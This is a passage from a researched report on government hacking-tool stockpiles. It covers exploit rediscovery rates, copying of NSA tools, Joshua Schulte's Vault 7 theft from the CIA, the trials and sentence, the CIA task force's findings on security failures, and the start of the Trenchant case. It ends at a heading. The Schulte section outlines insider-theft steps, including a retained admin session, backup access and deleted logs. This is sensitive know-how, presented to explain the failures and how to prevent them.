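The RAND figure of almost 6 percent of a stockpile independently discovered in a year comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017). Ablon and Bogart studied 207 exploits from a private research group they called BUSBY, whose members work in the "gray and white markets" for flaws, according to Lawfare. They treated the exploits as a stockpile whose owner regularly discards any that have become public, and calculated the share that outsiders had discovered and disclosed in each period.

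The median share was 5.76 percent for a year and 0.87 percent for a 90-day period. Over all fourteen years, with nothing cleared out, it was about 40 percent. A rate quoted without its period can therefore make the overlap look large or negligible. The annual rate also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used software makers' records to count how many flaws of high or critical severity (and, for OpenSSL, medium severity too) were reported by at least two different parties. They normally counted only reports made before the maker issued a patch, since there is little to gain from reporting a flaw that is already widely known.

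| Software | Period | Flaws | Found more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android (phone system) | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox (browser) | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Total | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The OpenSSL figure is probably too low. Two teams found OpenSSL's most famous flaw, Heartbleed, within days of each other in 2014, but the project's records credit only one. In Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of repeat discoveries came within a month of the first report.

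These rates are corrected figures. The first version of the paper counted some duplicate reports for Chrome that Google's automatic testing software had filed, and some cases in which one person had reported the same flaw twice. After critics responded, the researchers checked the records by hand, and the rates for Chrome and Firefox fell by about three percentage points. The first version also combined the rates with an estimate of the NSA's stock and suggested that rediscovery might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. Herr and colleagues removed this calculation because nobody outside the government knows what the agency's flaws are like.

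The two studies differ for several reasons. Ablon and Bogart compared a private collection with what the public found, whereas Herr and colleagues compared people who were all reporting flaws to the same makers. Such people often use the same automated tools on the same popular products, so they should find the same flaws more often. BUSBY's researchers wanted flaws they could turn into working exploits, and may have found them by methods that public researchers seldom use. The software also differed, since all four products in the second study are open source, meaning anyone can read the code, while about 60 percent of RAND's flaws were in closed products, mostly Microsoft's.

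The age of the flaws may matter as much. RAND's annual rate covers a whole stockpile, including flaws that had already been secret for years. Herr and colleagues counted from the first report of each flaw, and new flaws seem more likely to be found by someone else. About a quarter of RAND's exploits became public within eighteen months of their discovery, or roughly 17 percent a year, which is within the range of the rates for Chrome, Firefox and Android.

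Like RAND's study, the second does not show how often a rival service finds a flaw and keeps it secret. Ablon and Bogart thought the rate between rivals could be higher than their own estimate, because such services look for similar flaws with similar methods. It could also be lower, because a service with a few working exploits for a product has little reason to look for more. Herr and colleagues made a rough check against the Shadow Brokers' release. Outsiders had previously found one of five serious flaws in the release being used, a rate of 20 percent, but the researchers warned against reading much into so small a sample.

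### Losing a tool by using it

Both studies measure independent discovery and leave out copying, which is probably how Buckeye and APT31 got their exploits. An agency that relied on RAND's 6 percent figure when deciding whether to keep a flaw would overlook the risk of copying. That risk depends on how often the agency uses the exploit and against whom. Well-defended targets are the most likely to require a zero-day and also the most likely to record the attack.

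Better protection of the archive would not have prevented this kind of capture. An agency can limit what it exposes by sending as little code as possible, disguising it and removing it afterwards, but DoublePulsar was already disguised and Buckeye still got a working version. The agency can also avoid using its best exploits against its most capable opponents, though it often built them for those opponents.

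Buckeye seems to have had only a few NSA tools, and APT31 had to adapt code that it apparently didn't fully understand. Neither group's copying caused anything like WannaCry, because a spy who copies an exploit has the same reason as its first owner to keep the flaw secret. That secrecy also leaves the people at risk unwarned, and APT31's Jian existed for more than two years before Microsoft issued a patch. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) points out that once one rival has copied a tool, other attackers may follow.

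It is not publicly known whether the NSA noticed either loss at the time. An agency can look for such losses by searching foreign malware for distinctive features of its own code. Check Point linked Jian to EpMe this way, but only because the Shadow Brokers had published EpMe. Outsiders cannot recognise copies of NSA tools that never leaked, and Microsoft had attributed Jian to a Chinese group without mentioning an American original.

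## Vault 7: how a CIA developer took the agency's tools

On the evening of 20 April 2016, Joshua Schulte, a CIA developer who had helped write the agency's hacking tools, copied archives of them from its development network. He took far more than the Chinese groups that obtained NSA code before the Shadow Brokers' leak, which seem to have had only a few of that agency's tools. WikiLeaks began publishing parts of the archives on 7 March 2017, under the names Vault 7 and Vault 8. A jury convicted Schulte of the theft in 2022, and he is serving a forty-year sentence. He has always denied the theft.

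### The theft, step by step

Schulte worked from 2012 to 2016 as a software developer at the Center for Cyber Intelligence, the CIA's hacking unit. According to the prosecutors' account in *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York), he and his colleagues wrote tools for "human-enabled operations", in which a person with access to the target's computers helps install the tool. For a time he also helped administer a server and the programs that developers used to build the tools.

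Administrators decide who may open which files, so compartmentation does little to restrain them unless someone else controls their permissions. The CIA had given administrator powers to people who also wrote the code.

In March 2016, managers moved Schulte to a different branch after a dispute with another developer, and he lost his rights over a project he had worked on. In April he used his administrator privileges to restore them. The CIA noticed, and managers warned him and ordered that administrator privileges pass from the developers to another division. This was a sensible remedy because developers would no longer be able to decide what they themselves could read.

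But Schulte had secretly opened an administrator session on one of the servers before he lost his privileges, and it stayed open. Revoking a person's privileges may stop the next login without ending a session that is already running, so whoever revokes them also has to close every open session and check that the person's access is gone. Schulte also kept his job and his place in the office, although he had just broken the rules and had a grievance.

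On 20 April, after the other developers had left for the day, Schulte used the open session to restore his privileges and break into the backups. He copied the unit's entire archive of tool development. Backups are easy to overlook when an agency restricts access to its secrets. A developer may be able to open only certain projects on the live system, but a backup holds everybody's work, usually with older versions. The managers had responded to a dispute over one project, but an administrator could still reach the backups of every project. A rule requiring two people to open the backups would have forced Schulte to find an accomplice.

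He then restored the system to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files. Agencies can keep people from erasing the record of their own actions by copying every log entry to a separate machine that others run. Gaps in the logs might still have alerted someone looking for them, but the CIA did not learn of the theft until WikiLeaks published the files more than ten months later.

The prosecutors' statement does not explain how the files got from the office to Schulte's home. The obvious possibility is that he carried them out on a removable drive, and if he did, the controls on removable media failed too. From his home computer he sent the files to WikiLeaks, using anonymity software that WikiLeaks recommended to its sources. On 5 May he wiped the computer's internal drives. emptywheel's *Josh Schulte Sentenced to 40 Years* argues that he must have been in touch with WikiLeaks beforehand,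 because its ordinary submission system could not have accepted the files at the time. It is still unclear which server received them.

### What WikiLeaks published

WikiLeaks made 26 releases between March and November 2017. Courthouse News describes a collection of more than 7,000 pages with several hundred attachments. Most of the material came from a shared internal website where developers kept notes, manuals and instructions for one another. According to TRT World's *Ex-staffer convicted in 'biggest theft' of secret info in CIA history*, the material showed how the CIA broke into Apple and Android phones abroad and tried to turn internet-connected televisions into listening devices.

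WikiLeaks named many of the tools and described their purpose. Five of them show the range:

| Tool | What it did | What WikiLeaks published |
|---|---|---|
| Weeping Angel | Recorded sound through certain Samsung televisions while they appeared to be off | Notes and a manual |
| CherryBlossom | Took over wireless routers to watch or redirect their users' traffic | Manuals |
| Brutal Kangaroo | Carried implants into air-gapped networks on thumb drives | Manuals |
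| Marble | Disguised text inside CIA programs to make them harder to trace to the agency | Source code |
| Hive | Passed messages between implants and the CIA's own servers | Source code |

WikiLeaks announced Vault 8 as a series of source code releases but published only one, Hive. It said that neither Vault 7 nor Vault 8 contained zero-days that others could reuse, and that it was holding back usable weapons.

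WikiLeaks published mostly descriptions of the CIA's tools, whereas the Shadow Brokers had published finished exploits. To turn a description into a weapon, an attacker had to find the flaw and write the exploit again. No attack comparable to WannaCry followed the release.

Documents can still reveal a flaw to a skilled reader. Cisco's engineers searched the first release for references to their products and within ten days found a previously unknown flaw in more than 300 models of network switch. Cisco did not release a patch until May, and by then an outside researcher had published a working exploit. Apple, by contrast, said on the first evening that its latest iPhone software already fixed many of the flaws in the documents.

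The CIA probably lost more than the public did. Defenders learned from the manuals what to look for on their machines and in old records. In April 2017, Symantec matched the documents to a hacking group it had tracked for years as Longhorn, and linked the group to at least 40 targets in 16 countries. One published file listed when developers had added features to a tool, and those dates agreed closely with samples Symantec had already collected.

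The effect could be worse for human-enabled operations. If a security officer finds a CIA implant on a computer that outsiders cannot reach, the officer will ask who had been in the room. Emptywheel argues that the stolen files would let their recipients trace the agency's human sources in this way.

The CIA accepted that the leaked developers' notes were its own. But in 2022 it apparently still treated the name "Vault 8" as classified, though anyone could read it on the WikiLeaks site. In *The Schulte CIPA Transcripts*, emptywheel concluded that the government had not conceded that the source code came from the CIA. The article discusses records of closed hearings that she and Matthew Russell Lee, a reporter who covered the trials, persuaded the court to unseal in redacted form.

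At one hearing, prosecutors argued that a member of the public who downloaded the files and gave them to a friend could be violating the Espionage Act. Judge Jesse Furman, who presided over the 2022 retrial, found this "striking". He came to think that passing on already public material was probably not a crime by itself, but might be if the sender's position confirmed that the files were genuine. A foreign intelligence service learns more from a leaked file when an official confirms it is genuine, which may explain why the CIA was so reticent.

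### The investigation and the trials

The FBI interviewed Schulte several times in March 2017. He denied everything and, according to prosecutors, misled investigators by inventing ways the files could have left the CIA. Agents also searched his New York apartment that month and found a desktop computer with images and videos of child sexual abuse hidden under several layers of encryption. They arrested him on charges over this material on 24 August 2017. A grand jury added the leak charges on 18 June 2018, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Former CIA agent accused of sending classified information to WikiLeaks*.

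Schulte kept disclosing information from jail. In about April 2018 he gave reporters at two newspapers a search warrant affidavit that the court had ordered him not to share. He then used smuggled phones to set up anonymous accounts for what he called an "information war" against the government, and to email a reporter classified details about the CIA's development network and the number of staff in particular groups. The CIA had already cut off his access to its computers, but he could still disclose what he remembered.

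#### The hung jury of 2020

The first trial on the leak charges began on 4 February 2020. On 9 March the jurors told the judge, Paul Crotty, that they agreed on two counts but were deadlocked on the others. They found Schulte guilty of contempt of court and of lying to the FBI. Crotty declared a mistrial on the remaining counts, which included the theft.

#### The convictions of 2022

Schulte represented himself at the retrial, which began in June 2022. "Hundreds of people had access," he told the jury, and any of them could have stolen the files. He denied having a motive and said that the FBI and the CIA had needed a scapegoat for an embarrassing loss, so investigators had decided he was guilty and "then worked backward". The CIA's own inquiry had found serious weaknesses in the network, which made it harder to rule out that somebody else had exploited them.

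Prosecutors relied heavily on indirect evidence because, they said, Schulte had deleted the logs and wiped his drives. They told the jury that he wanted "to burn to the ground" the work he had helped create because he thought the CIA had ignored his complaints. Their technical witnesses testified that the material on WikiLeaks matched a backup from 3 March 2016, and that somebody had opened that backup on the evening of 20 April, when Schulte's hidden session was active.

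Schulte's Google searches were a weaker piece of evidence. In trial transcripts that emptywheel quotes, FBI agent Richard Evanchec testified that Schulte had searched for WikiLeaks only three times before August 2016, but 39 times between then and January 2017. Schulte, questioning him, argued that 80 percent of these were not searches, because Google records the use of its news service differently. Evanchec could not recall consulting the FBI's technical experts. Emptywheel thought Schulte was more interested in proving that he was the cleverest person in the room than in proving his innocence. But his point had some force, because the searches increased in the week the Shadow Brokers first posted, when anyone who wrote hacking tools for a living had reason to follow news of leaks.

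The argument about access was much less effective at explaining the timing. Hundreds of people may have been able to read the files, but few can have had administrator access to the backups on 20 April. To accept the argument, the jury would have had to believe that another person with that access used it on the same evening as Schulte, who had just lost a dispute with his managers. On 13 July 2022, after more than three days of deliberation, the jury convicted him on all nine counts.

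In August 2023 Furman threw out one of the nine convictions, for obstruction of justice, because Schulte had not intended his false statements to the FBI to obstruct a grand jury. Furman found ample evidence for the other eight, four under the Espionage Act and four for computer crimes. A third jury convicted Schulte in September 2023 of receiving, possessing and transporting child abuse images.

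### The sentence and the appeal

Furman sentenced Schulte on 1 February 2024 to 40 years in prison and a lifetime of supervision after release. Prosecutors had asked for life. RCFP's *A record sentence in the ‘Vault 7’ leak case*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, an American legal organisation for journalists, lists how the sentence divides among the counts. Together with the total for the leak case in the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, the list gives the following:

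| Offences | Term |
|---|---|
| Gathering secret defence information and passing it on | 10 years |
| Trying to pass on more, and breaking into a computer to obtain classified information | 10 years |
| Sending harmful commands to government computers | 10 years |
| Breaking into a government computer for information, contempt of court, and lying to the FBI | 3 years 4 months |
| Child abuse images | 6 years 8 months |

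The leak, the hacking and his conduct during the investigation therefore account for 33 years and four months of the sentence, and the child abuse images for the rest. Emptywheel wrote that the terms for the images and for espionage ran concurrently, but they add up to forty years only if served consecutively.

No American had received a longer sentence for disclosing defence secrets, except in cases of traditional spying for a foreign state. Chelsea Manning, an army analyst who gave WikiLeaks more than 700,000 documents, received 35 years from a military court, which President Obama reduced to about seven. The next longest sentence was 63 months, given to Reality Winner, an NSA contractor who sent a classified document to a news site.

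#### Why it was so long

Prosecutors based their case for life imprisonment on Schulte's intent. They argued that he had stolen the files to harm the United States, and compared him to Robert Hanssen and Aldrich Ames, who received life sentences for selling secrets to Russia. Prosecutors usually charge people who leak to the press under a provision that requires only a belief that the information *could* be used to injure the country. Schulte was the first leaker they charged under a stricter provision, which requires an intent or reason to believe that the information *is to be* used that way. They did not use the main espionage statute, which covers delivery to a foreign government, because he had sent the files to WikiLeaks.

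Furman also applied a "terrorism enhancement", which lengthens the recommended sentence for certain crimes meant to influence a government or retaliate against it. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress made breaking into a computer to obtain defence secrets one of the eligible crimes. The defence estimated that the enhancement added ten to twelve years, according to The Dissenter's *'Terrorism Enhancement' Applied Against Ex-CIA Programmer For Leaking Represents A Stark Development*. The defence objected that Schulte had been angry about a transfer at work and had no political cause. His talk of an "information war" dated from after his arrest. Furman thought retaliation against the government was enough, whatever had prompted it.

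Press-freedom campaigners worried about the precedent. Chip Gibbons of Defending Rights & Dissent, an American civil liberties group, said the government had used "an isolated and unpopular defendant" to expand what it could do to journalists' sources. Prosecutors could bring the same computer charge against a future leaker who acted in the public interest, and the same enhancement would apply. But much about this case is unusual. Schulte took a whole archive, went to trial three times and kept leaking from jail. Furman cited his complete lack of remorse and said he had acted out of "anger, spite and perceived grievance". RCFP thought later courts could distinguish the case on such grounds, though it found the prosecutors' theory of intent worryingly easy to stretch.

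Schulte told the court that prosecutors had once offered him a ten-year plea deal, according to Fortune (2024). He said he refused because it would have required him to give up his right to appeal. If that is true, the government was once willing to accept a quarter of the sentence he received.

#### The appeal

Schulte's challenge to his convictions was apparently still undecided in the summer of 2025. On 18 July, Furman refused to delay the government's permanent seizure of the electronics from his apartment while an appeal was pending, as Lee reported in *In Josh Schulte Case Press Won Some CIPA Unsealing*.

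The same appeals court had already received a separate group of cases about his treatment in a Brooklyn jail, where he said guards deprived him of sleep and exposed him to extreme cold. A lower court had dismissed them in September 2024, partly because he had by then moved to a federal penitentiary in Florence, Colorado. In July 2025 the Second Circuit (2025) dismissed seven of his eight appeals as having no arguable basis, let one continue, and warned him against making more meritless filings. In September it refused to reconsider.

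### What officials say it cost

The Justice Department says the theft was the largest data breach in the CIA's history and cost the agency hundreds of millions of dollars. It also says the disclosures immediately damaged the CIA's ability to collect foreign intelligence and put its staff, programmes and sources at direct risk. A former CIA deputy director for digital innovation called the breach a "digital Pearl Harbor" at trial.

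The public evidence for the cost of the leak is an unclassified letter that the CIA's deputy director sent to the court before sentencing. The government submitted further details in a classified filing, which the public and independent experts cannot examine. Both documents were meant to support a request for a life sentence, so the agency had no reason to choose a low estimate. A figure of $300 million also circulates, which Emptywheel took from Lee's report of what Furman said at the sentencing hearing, but nobody has published a calculation.

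The amount is still plausible. RAND roughly estimated for the Marine Corps that maintaining just five cyber weapons for five years could cost a comparable sum. The CIA had lost the development archives of its whole hacking unit and would have had to replace any tool that a foreign service could now recognise. In a note he wrote after coming under suspicion, Schulte predicted that the CIA would stop all its operations while it worked out what had leaked, and that his former colleagues would have to "completely re-write everything". He had an interest in appearing sympathetic, but little reason to exaggerate the damage.

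The claim that the leak endangered people is harder to test. The danger is plausible, since an implant that somebody installed by hand can point to that person, but officials have not publicly identified anyone whom the leak exposed or harmed. Outsiders can confirm only that security companies used the documents to recognise CIA operations. That reveals little about the damage, because nobody outside the agency knows how many of those operations were still running.

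The largest uncertainty is what happened to the material WikiLeaks did not publish. Prosecutors say Schulte sent it the entire archive, but it released source code for only a few tools. Emptywheel writes that most of the stolen source code, the most sensitive part, has never been publicly accounted for, and suspects that WikiLeaks may have shared some of it selectively. She also calls the leak one of Russia's most successful attacks on the United States, but offers no proof that Russia received the code. Schulte wrote in his note that such tools are much more valuable to a rival when the country that lost them does not know, because the rival can secretly trace that country's operations. A foreign service that obtained the code before March 2017 would have had that advantage for up to ten months.

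## What the CIA's own inquiry found

After WikiLeaks began publishing the CIA's hacking tools, the agency set up a WikiLeaks Task Force to investigate the loss. The public version of its final report, dated 17 October 2017, is mostly about the agency failings that made the theft easy to carry out and hard to detect. It refers to the thief only as a CIA employee.

### How the report became public

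The task force wrote its Top Secret report for Mike Pompeo, then the CIA's director, and his deputy. An excerpt became evidence at Joshua Schulte's trial in February 2020, and Inner City Press, a news site that had fought for its release, posted it. Most of the press noticed it only in June, when Senator Ron Wyden's office gave the Washington Post a copy it had obtained from the Justice Department. emptywheel's *The Other Things the Press Missed by Ignoring the Details* (2020) pointed out that the excerpt had been public for four months and that witnesses at the trial had revealed more than the report did.

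The excerpt has a cover and nine numbered pages. The last is page 49, so at least forty pages are missing. The government blacked out much of the nine, and the remaining text would fill about three ordinary pages. The task force labelled its recommendations with letters and numbers, and the highest labels visible are A5, B9 and C8. If the numbering has no gaps, there were at least 22 recommendations. The public can read only A5 in full. According to a transcript by Southern District Reporters, a prosecutor told the retrial court that Judge Paul Crotty, who presided over the 2020 trial, had read the entire report.

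### The size of the loss

The task force estimated that the employee had taken at least 180 gigabytes and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes. It compared these amounts to 11.6 million and 2.2 billion Microsoft Word pages, though much of a software archive is not text.

Investigators knew what the development network, DevLAN, had held and what WikiLeaks had published, but not how much else the thief had copied. They lacked full records of the copying because DevLAN had no user activity monitoring and only weak logging on its servers, and Schulte had deleted many of the logs. The task force admitted that its account of the theft's scope and timing rested on "educated assumptions".

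Prosecutors later had better evidence. According to emptywheel, they showed that Schulte had tried to confirm that a terabyte of data had transferred properly before he wiped his drives at home. If that was the stolen material, the theft was much closer to the lower estimate, but the terabyte may have included other files or been only part of what he took.

### The missing controls

#### Monitoring and server logs

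On the evening of the theft, user activity monitoring could have flagged Schulte's behavior as unusual and alerted a security officer while he was still copying. The task force thought that monitoring and better server auditing "could have deterred, detected, and possibly prevented the theft".

The Center for Cyber Intelligence, the CIA's hacking unit, had not worked with the agency's counterintelligence staff to install either. A former senior intelligence official said the hackers had overestimated their ability to find out who was logging on and what those users were doing, according to a Washington Post story reprinted by IOL. Contractors maintained the network, and the official described a "misunderstanding" between them and the people who ran the unit.

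Emptywheel writes that a colleague and friend of Schulte's, whom the court called "Michael", testified to seeing Schulte steal files. The CIA still did not learn of the theft for months. An automatic alert could have gone to someone whose job was to act on it.

#### Shared passwords

DevLAN's users shared administrator passwords. According to Schneier on Security's *CIA Dirty Laundry Aired* (2020), the whole team used the same ones and posted them on its intranet. In chat messages that came out at the trial, developers joked that the CIA's internal security staff would go nuts if they knew. They justified the practice by saying that only members of their own branch could open the intranet.

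Sharing a password makes the logs less useful and makes it harder to cut off one person, because revoking his privileges does little until somebody changes the password. Prosecutors said Schulte had left a session open and did not need a shared password to get back in, but the practice helped his argument that hundreds of people had access to the files. At the 2022 retrial, he drew out so much testimony about DevLAN's weaknesses that Judge Jesse Furman suggested he might need no more witnesses on the subject, according to another transcript by Southern District Reporters.

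#### Compartmentation

The CIA had not compartmented most of its sensitive cyber weapons, so people with access to the network could reach far more than their own projects. The former official said, though, that access was highly restricted and that the network was in a separate building away from headquarters.

Compartmentation would have limited an ordinary developer to a small part of the archive, but it would have stopped Schulte only if it had also covered the backups and restricted administrators.

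#### Removable media and old data

The task force found no effective controls on removable media. At the trial, prosecutors presented evidence that Schulte had put outside CDs and thumb drives into his CIA workstation. Requiring registered drives or a second person's approval, the usual restrictions, would have made that harder. The lower estimate of 180 gigabytes fits on a single thumb drive. The upper estimate of 34 terabytes would have taken several large hard disks in 2016 and many hours of copying, which would have been much harder to hide.

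The unit's developers knew the risk well, since one of their tools, Brutal Kangaroo, worked through thumb drives. Emptywheel suggests that Schulte, who had worked on that tool at home, may have used it to take the files, but nobody has publicly shown this.

Users also had indefinite access to old data. An agency can move finished projects to an offline archive and delete old backups on a schedule, so that a thief gets only recent work. Old versions are still worth protecting because they may be running on a target's computers and defenders can match them with old samples, as Symantec did after Vault 7.

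#### Plans for exposure

The unit had not prepared what the task force called mitigation packages for tools that became public. The released pages do not describe what these packages would contain, but a useful one would presumably list the operations that depended on the tool, the steps for withdrawing it and a possible replacement.

Sean Roche, a former deputy director for digital innovation at the CIA, testified at the trial that after WikiLeaks published the files, the agency had to put together a team to assess the risk to operations across the world, and that it shut down the vast majority of them. Meanwhile, foreign security services were reading the same files. Better planning could have shortened the time in which operations and the people involved in them were exposed, though it could not have saved a tool that WikiLeaks had described in public.

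#### Warning signs

The CIA also failed to act on signs that someone with access had become a risk. The task force blamed poor communication among the offices that each had some of the relevant information, including human resources, medical services, security and the person's managers. A manager may know about a quarrel and a security officer about a broken rule, while nobody is responsible for considering the two together.

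The trial showed that the problem went beyond poor communication. According to emptywheel, colleagues and senior officials up to the CIA's executive director, Meroe Park, had concerns about Schulte's reliability, but none of them put him on leave or succeeded in cutting off his access to the vulnerable systems.

### Why DevLAN met every requirement

The Center for Cyber Intelligence told the task force that DevLAN had met all the agency's requirements at the time of the theft, and the task force agreed. The CIA had certified and accredited the network, which means assessors had checked it against the required controls and an official had approved it for use.

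The requirements themselves were weak. The CIA had one set of rules for its enterprise system, the main network most staff used, and looser ones for "mission systems" such as DevLAN, which individual parts of the agency ran for their own work. The task force called the CIA an early leader in securing the enterprise system, and the former official called its protection against insiders the "gold standard". But the rules for mission systems did not require user activity monitoring, as the government's directive of February 2014 did, so the agency's own rules seem to have lagged two years behind the national one. Accreditation also could not prevent bad daily habits, such as posting passwords on an intranet.

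The task force called these separate systems "shadow IT". In most companies the term means software or devices that employees use without approval, but the CIA's mission systems were official. They were outside the control of the central IT staff, and their owners could decide how to police themselves, or whether to do so at all. The owners argued that central control would slow them down and limit what their systems could do. The task force accepted that this was often a valid reason, but thought the arrangement had put the agency at unacceptable risk. No single officer could ensure that every system was built securely and stayed secure, so nobody was accountable when DevLAN was insecure. The NSA, where separate directorates had run their own networks, had a similar problem.

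The task force thought the unit had put building weapons ahead of securing its own systems. The CIA had also been slow to extend monitoring to mission systems because of "resource choices and cultural resistance", even though earlier leaks from other agencies had shown the need. The task force did not blame the unit's current managers, most of whom had arrived after the theft.

The former official agreed with most of the findings but rejected the suggestion that the unit was careless with its secrets. The theft came less than six months into a reorganisation that emphasised computer security, including on networks like DevLAN. He knew the unit's operations and may have wanted to defend its record, but his objection is mainly about intentions. His account of the hackers' mistaken belief about auditing supports the task force's finding that protection was inadequate.

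### 321 days without detection

The CIA did not learn that its tools had been stolen on 20 April 2016 until WikiLeaks' announcement on 7 March 2017, 321 days later. Until then, it could not withdraw the tools or warn anyone using them.

The task force said its warning that the CIA might still not have noticed a theft by a hostile state also applied to the vast majority of data on the agency's mission systems. This is the most serious finding in the excerpt because it extends well beyond hacking tools. If the CIA could not detect the copying of its most sensitive software, it also had little basis for saying that nobody had copied its other data.

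Some officials want technology companies to build backdoors into encryption so that governments can read protected messages. In TechTarget's *CIA unaware of Vault 7 theft until WikiLeaks dump*, Jake Williams, a former NSA engineer who founded the security company Rendition Infosec, found it hard to imagine trusting an intelligence or law enforcement agency with such access after up to 34 terabytes had left the CIA unnoticed. He reasoned that a backdoor could be far easier to leak. The CIA might have kept a backdoor on its better protected enterprise system, but it had not monitored the hacking unit's network even though the unit handled some of the agency's most sensitive material.

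### Why the "Gold" folder may have survived

DevLAN held its data in several places. Stash was a repository for source code, and Confluence was the developers' internal website. The task force believed that WikiLeaks had everything in both. A separate Gold folder held the final versions of all the tools and their source code. The task force judged, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have it, for three reasons:

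- The folder was better protected than the rest of DevLAN.
- WikiLeaks had published material from Stash, although Gold held newer versions that were easier to exploit.
- At several terabytes, the folder would have been harder to carry out.

WikiLeaks' choice of material is weak evidence of what it had, because it had said it was holding back usable weapons and would probably not have published the Gold versions even if it had them. Three weeks after the task force finished its report, which said that WikiLeaks had published only limited source code, WikiLeaks released the source code for Hive. As emptywheel notes, the release made that statement out of date but did not necessarily undermine the judgement about Gold.

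The argument based on size is stronger. The folder would easily fit within the task force's upper estimate of 34 terabytes, but not within the single terabyte in the trial evidence, unless Schulte compressed the files or sent them in several batches. Prosecutors later said that he had taken the unit's entire archive of tool development. That description fits the loss of everything in Stash and Confluence and does not necessarily include Gold.

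If WikiLeaks did not get the Gold folder, it lacked the most convenient copies of the CIA's tools. But Stash also contained source code, and a skilled programmer with that code and the developers' notes could build many of the tools. The better protection on Gold shows that the agency could secure files on DevLAN when it chose to.

### What the task force recommended

Recommendation A5 was that the CIA separate knowledge, tools and people, using separate facilities and networks as well as written procedures. Under such a system, a researcher who discovers a flaw might not be able to open the finished exploit, and the person who maintains the server might not be able to read about the flaw or open the exploit. A thief would then need several people's access to take a working collection.

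Such separation ran against the unit's habits. The task force blamed a culture that had too often put "creativity and collaboration" ahead of security.

Another recommendation, mostly redacted, concerned the people with the most access. The CIA's security reviews and training had focused on privileged users of the enterprise system and left out mission system administrators and tool developers. Schulte belonged to both groups. At least nine more recommendations dealt with missed warning signs, but the public cannot read them.

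### Wyden's questions

Congress had passed a law in 2014, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, that let the Department of Homeland Security order federal agencies to adopt particular security measures. It exempted the intelligence agencies, according to FCW's *Lax cybersecurity at CIA unit led to Vault 7 leaks*. In a letter of 16 June 2020 to John Ratcliffe, the director of national intelligence, Wyden (2020) wrote that Congress had expected these agencies to do more than the rest of the government and that the exemption had been a mistake. He asked for unclassified answers on four subjects by 17 July:

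| Subject | The situation Wyden described |
|---|---|
| A second proof of identity, besides a password, to protect the agencies' .gov domain names | The intelligence agencies had not adopted it. Other agencies had been given ten days to do so in January 2019. |
| DMARC, which helps stop forged email | The CIA, the National Reconnaissance Office and Ratcliffe's own office had not enabled it. Nearly 80 percent of federal agencies had. |
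| JWICS, the intelligence agencies' top-secret network | According to press reports, users could log on without a second proof of identity. |
| 22 security recommendations from the intelligence community's inspector general | Twenty were left over from earlier reviews. |

Wyden did not ask whether the CIA had fixed DevLAN or carried out the task force's recommendations. His staff could check the email protection from outside with public tools, but they could not check a classified network that way. The letter therefore offered evidence that the intelligence agencies were still slow to adopt ordinary precautions, but it did not address the particular failures behind the theft.

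It is unclear whether Ratcliffe replied. Wyden raised a related issue with Ratcliffe's successor, Avril Haines, after her confirmation hearing in January 2021. A law requires civilian agencies to encrypt their data, and he asked whether she would support extending it to the intelligence agencies' unclassified systems. Haines wrote that she looked forward to learning more about the existing requirements and would welcome further discussion if new legislation was necessary, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Responses to Questions for the Record* (2021). The extension would not have covered DevLAN, which was a classified network.

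Thomas Rid, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, was among the analysts who thought Congress had done too little. The 2017 theft of customer records from the credit agency Equifax had drawn far more scrutiny than the losses at the NSA and the CIA.

### Whether the CIA fixed the problems

The CIA would not comment on the report in 2020. Its press secretary, Timothy Barrett, said only that the agency worked to adopt "best-in-class technologies" against changing threats. Emptywheel thought the CIA had been slow to act on one of the report's concerns, because it did not put Michael on paid leave until 2019, almost two years after the report. But his case is about how the CIA handled one employee, and is weak evidence about the state of its networks.

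Official reports from other intelligence bodies suggest that similar weaknesses lasted for years. The intelligence community's inspector general reported on the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for April to September 2019, and according to MeriTalk, the office needed better controls against privileged users who might alter or take classified data. In June 2023 the Defense Intelligence Agency's inspector general issued an audit of the plan to modernise JWICS, the network Wyden had asked about. The inspector general also evaluated the agency's information security that year in a classified report, according to the DIA Office of Inspector General's *SAR List*.

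Neither body was examining the CIA. The CIA has its own inspector general, but the public may wait a long time for the findings. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2014), covering April to September of that year, was secret until the agency approved a version for release in April 2024, more than nine years later. If later reports take as long, those covering the months after the task force finished its work will not come out until about 2027.

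## A contractor's manager who sold hacking tools, and the Coruna iPhone kit

The CIA's task force could recommend changes only to the agency's own networks, but companies write many of the tools agencies use and keep copies of them. Peter Williams, a manager at a company called Trenchant, stole its code for more than three years and sold it to a Russian broker. A judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison in February 2026. A week later Google described Coruna, an iPhone hacking kit that a suspected Russian espionage group and Chinese criminals had both used in 2025. Two former employees of Trenchant's parent company told TechCrunch, a technology news site, that Trenchant had built at least part of the kit. Nobody has shown that the kit spread through Williams's sales.

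### Trenchant and its manager

The American defence contractor L3Harris created Trenchant in 2018 by buying and merging two small Australian firms, Azimuth Security and Linchpin Labs. Azimuth had built the tool that the FBI used in 2016 to unlock the iPhone of a terrorist in San Bernardino, California, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, which draws on court papers. Trenchant's researchers look for flaws in phones and software and write exploits for them, which the company sells to the members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

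A supplier has to keep its source code after delivering a tool, because the exploit may need updating whenever the target's software changes. Trenchant's archive therefore probably held tools that several governments relied on.

Williams, an Australian, had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, his country's equivalent of the NSA, from around 2007 to the mid-2010s, according to Uren (2025). He helped vet products for classified networks there. In 2016 he joined one of the firms that became Trenchant. He moved to its Washington office in July 2023 and became general manager in October 2024.

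His "super-user" access to the company's secure network let him see all its logs, user activity and data, including the hacking tools. Schulte's administrator privileges at the CIA had posed much the same risk.

### How he took and sold the code

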